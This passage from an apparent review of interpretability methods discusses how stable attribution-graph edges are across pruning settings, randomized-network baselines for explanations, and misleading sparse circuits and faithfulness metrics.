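Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applied the same kind of test to attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had called their pruning thresholds arbitrary, and Parekh measured what difference the thresholds make. The CIRCUS method computes one graph for a prompt, prunes it under several settings, and gives each edge a stability score:

stability = pruned graphs that contain the edge / all pruned graphs

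CIRCUS labels an edge core if it appears in every graph (a score of 1), contingent if it appears in at least half but not all, and noise if it appears in fewer than half. Here is an invented example with three prunings of the Dallas graph.

| Edge | Graph A | Graph B | Graph C | Stability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Core |
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Core |
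| "say a capital" → "say Austin" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Core |
| "capital" → "say a capital" | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 | Contingent |
| "Dallas" → "say Austin" | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | Contingent |
| "names of countries" → "say Austin" | No | No | Yes | 0.33 | Noise |

The three graphs have four, five and five edges, and three edges appear in all of them. A drawing of only the shared edges doesn't depend on which of the three settings the author chose. But it omits the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" and shows no cause for "say a capital". Someone who sees only this drawing could infer a simpler causal story than any of the three graphs suggests, which is a good reason to print the other edges too.

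If each setting prunes harder than the last, the core is the same as the most heavily pruned graph, and comparing the settings adds nothing. Parekh therefore combined settings that keep few nodes but many edges with settings that keep many nodes but few edges.

With nine such settings, the average overlap between two pruned graphs was 0.33 for Gemma-2 (2B) and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. So if two researchers chose different settings, typically only about a third of the edges in either graph would appear in both. The core still accounted for an average of 81% of the total edge strength in Gemma's unpruned graphs (50 prompts) and 89% in Llama's (20 prompts). The weaker edges change most, so the choice of settings matters less to researchers who read only the strongest edges.

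Parekh's abstract describes the core as about 40 times smaller than all the pruned graphs combined. In the paper's only breakdown, 625 edges (2.5%) were core, about 6,200 were contingent, and 73% were noise. The 2.5% matches the 40-fold figure, but it comes from a run with three settings that each pruned harder than the last. The core in that run is therefore the strictest graph, and the "noise" consists of edges that appeared only at the loosest setting. These edges are weak, but the procedure does not show that they are false.

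Parekh also tested whether the core matters to the model's output. On 20 prompts, he copied the activity of the core nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the combined graphs. This is fairly good evidence that the core nodes matter, but the evidence that stability scores are a good guide to individual edges is weaker. In a rough intervention test, an edge's score correlated with the effect of removing it at only 0.29. On 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the core retained no more of the graph's influence than random edges did.

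CIRCUS adds only about 5% to the time needed to produce a graph, so authors could easily report stability scores. But all the prunings start from the same transcoder. If the transcoder fails to capture a step that the model takes, that step will be missing from every version of the graph, and if it adds a step that the model doesn't take, that step may well end up in the core.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) works on a similar principle, but varies the data instead of the thresholds. Its circuits, which come from image models, include a component only if it turns up often enough across 1,000 random deletions from the dataset. The circuits stayed very similar when the whole procedure ran 40 times with different random numbers, partly because the method is designed to leave out borderline components.

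### The dead salmon

A stable result can still be meaningless. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. These matches occurred by chance, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

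*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The sanity checks described earlier showed this for saliency maps, and the paper cites similar findings for sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods.

The paper's proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomized copies of the network and ask how often they give an equally good result. If T is the score of the explanation and B is the number of randomized copies, then

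p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies score at least as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies can be enough to get p below 0.05, because p is 1/21 if none of them scores as well as the real network.

The paper's own experiments applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Random layers still pass along information about which words a review contains, and the words alone reveal a lot about its tone. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomized copies. In another model, Pythia-160M, probes for the location of named places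 clearly beat the randomized copies in the last layers.

These experiments are good evidence that "better than chance" is the wrong standard for a probe. They aren't direct evidence about circuits, for which the paper relies on other people's work. The paper recommends comparing circuits with those found in a random model. Shi and colleagues came closest to this, but they compared published circuits with random parts of the same trained model.

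The paper acknowledges that beating a randomized network is a weak test, because more than one explanation may pass it. In its example, A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Neither more data nor a preference for small circuits would help to choose between them. Either path is actually enough. An experimenter can discover this by switching A on when the input is off. The output comes on, which the circuit with only B can't explain.

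ACDC is a method that removes edges one at a time if the model can do without them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the method's output depends on the order in which it tries the edges, so a trivial choice can change the finished diagram. In the previous example, if ACDC tries A first, it will remove A and then have to keep B, and the diagram will show B as essential.

To make this comparison for attribution graphs, researchers could train a transcoder on a randomized model, draw graphs from it, and ask experienced annotators to name the nodes and explain what the model did. If the explanations sounded as coherent as those for a trained model, coherence would be weak evidence that an explanation is right. The annotators who read BERT's example sentences found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, though BERT was fully trained.

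Defenders of attribution graphs could reply that the graphs are only a source of hypotheses, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements. That defense seems fair when a researcher goes on to test the hypothesis, but it is weaker when a graph is published with a caption explaining how the model reached its answer.

### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

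In 2025, Gao and colleagues tried to make the model itself easier to read by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They then used an algorithm to search for a small set of units that can still perform a narrow task when all the others are held at fixed values. The resulting circuits are small enough to follow unit by unit.

A researcher who repeated this work also got small, readable circuits, but found that they could misrepresent the model. In one test, the circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this nonsense task, yet the algorithm found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed only about ten. That difference is mildly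 reassuring, but a reader who saw only the 30-unit diagram could not tell that the model never does the nonsense task.

In another test, the model completed sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". A circuit can produce the right pronoun by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The algorithm was given only sentences with one man and one woman, where both rules work. When both people had the same gender, the model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Over 100 runs with different random starting points, the algorithm often found a circuit that used only the opposite-gender rule and failed almost completely on the same-gender sentences.

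Units can also gain new functions when the rest of the model is removed. One unit detected questions in the circuit but not in the original model, so a reader could describe its behavior in the circuit correctly and still be wrong about the model.

One way a tiny circuit can look sufficient is that the removed parts cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four units contribute to the model's preference for "him" over "her":

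1 + 2 + 6 − 5 = 4

If an algorithm removes the last two units, the remaining contributions are 1 + 2 = 3. This is close to the original total of 4, so a circuit with only the first two units seems to explain the behavior. But removing only the unit that contributes 6 would give −2, and the model would output "her". The algorithm removed the most important unit, but the total barely changed because it also removed a unit that nearly canceled it. In a large network, an algorithm can choose from an enormous number of such combinations. A better test removes many random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant units, or searches for the most damaging subset, because the removed contributions will then usually not cancel.

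Attribution graphs are probably less prone to this error because their pruning ranks nodes by influence rather than searching for deletions that preserve the right answer. Nobody seems to have checked this properly, though, and the ranking discards the signs of the edges, so a reader still can't tell whether the deleted parts were unimportant or had effects that canceled out.

Seth and colleagues give two more reasons not to rely on a single measure of faithfulness. Their IOI circuit for Gemma-2 (2B) scored a perfect 1.00 when the rest of the model received activity from altered prompts, but only 0.24 when it received zeros. In GPT-2 small, a method called CD-T found an IOI circuit that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on these two tests, but its 15 top-ranked parts included 12 MLP layers and none of the well-known heads from the published circuit. A diagram of those 15 parts would give a very different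 picture of how the model completes the sentence about Mary and John.

### Showing the instability to readers

Readers might adjust their confidence if a figure showed how different it might have been. CIRCUS would let authors label each edge as core, contingent or noise. CircuitKIT can show two or more circuits from different samples, methods or tasks side by side, with heatmaps of their stability and charts of how well their scores agree. Seth and colleagues say this makes agreement visible "at a glance". Neither Seth and colleagues nor Parekh report testing whether these displays make readers more cautious or more accurate.

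The chart experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether showing readers conflicting circuits would change their beliefs. Kaul's counterfactual charts lowered confidence mainly in weak relationships, as a display of instability should. But Kale's participants responded too little to the evidence in every display, so a reader might see a page of conflicting circuits and still keep their original explanation.

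The labels could also mislead readers, because "core" sounds like a statement about the model but means only that an edge survived every pruning setting the author tried. In the XOR network from the previous section, the CLT had no second-layer features, so no threshold could have revealed the missing step, and the false one-step account could still have earned a perfect stability score.

The prediction experiment from the section on user studies could test for both effects. One group of researchers would see a plain graph, another the same graph with stability scores, and a third several prunings side by side. A useful display would lower confidence mainly where the predictions were wrong. The experiment should include some graphs like the XOR one, where the most stable edges are misleading, to test whether the scores make people more confident in a mistake.
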